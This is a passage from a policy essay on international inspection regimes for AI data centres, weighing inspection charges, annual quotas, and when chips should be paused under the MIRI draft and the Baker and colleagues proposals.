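Charging the requesting state for an inspection could make governments even more reluctant to ask for one. They already avoid requesting chemical inspections because a clean result would embarrass them. A charge would also fail to deter espionage, the most serious abuse, since a rival might gladly pay millions for a look at a leading model. States should therefore be charged only for requests proven dishonest, and managed access has to prevent espionage. An annual limit, such as the draft's 20 inspections, would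 restrain harassment, but if a blocking vote replaced consensus, a guilty state's allies could use up the quota with harmless requests.

**The agreement should state what happens when the facts remain unclear.** The Convention leaves this open, and the sanctions on Iraq continued for as long as doubts remained. Under the MIRI draft, if the technical staff cannot get sufficient assurance that chips at a declared site are not being used for prohibited work, the owner must switch them off. This puts the burden of persuasion on the owner, but only for the use of the chips, and failing to meet it is not a finding of guilt.

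Baker and colleagues propose a more gradual response. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious area closely, then request more intrusive access. In extreme cases they could demand a temporary pause, and the other states could impose partial penalties.

A rival could exploit any rule that required a shutdown whenever compliance was in doubt. State A might benefit from an accusation that stopped a competitor's data centre for a month, even if inspectors found nothing. A company might also lack records for an innocent reason, such as a promise to delete customers' data. Technical experts cannot decide for governments how much uncertainty to tolerate. War on the Rocks argues that, in the nuclear test-ban talks, the number of inspections each side would accept reflected a political judgment on that question.

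Those objections are reasons to limit the rule. A pause should apply only to the chips in question and end after a fixed number of days unless inspectors can name a specific gap that the company could still close. If the company has shown everything it reasonably can, it should face closer monitoring but no finding of breach. If it destroyed records after receiving notice, the state should answer for that breach, even if no one proves that the run took place.
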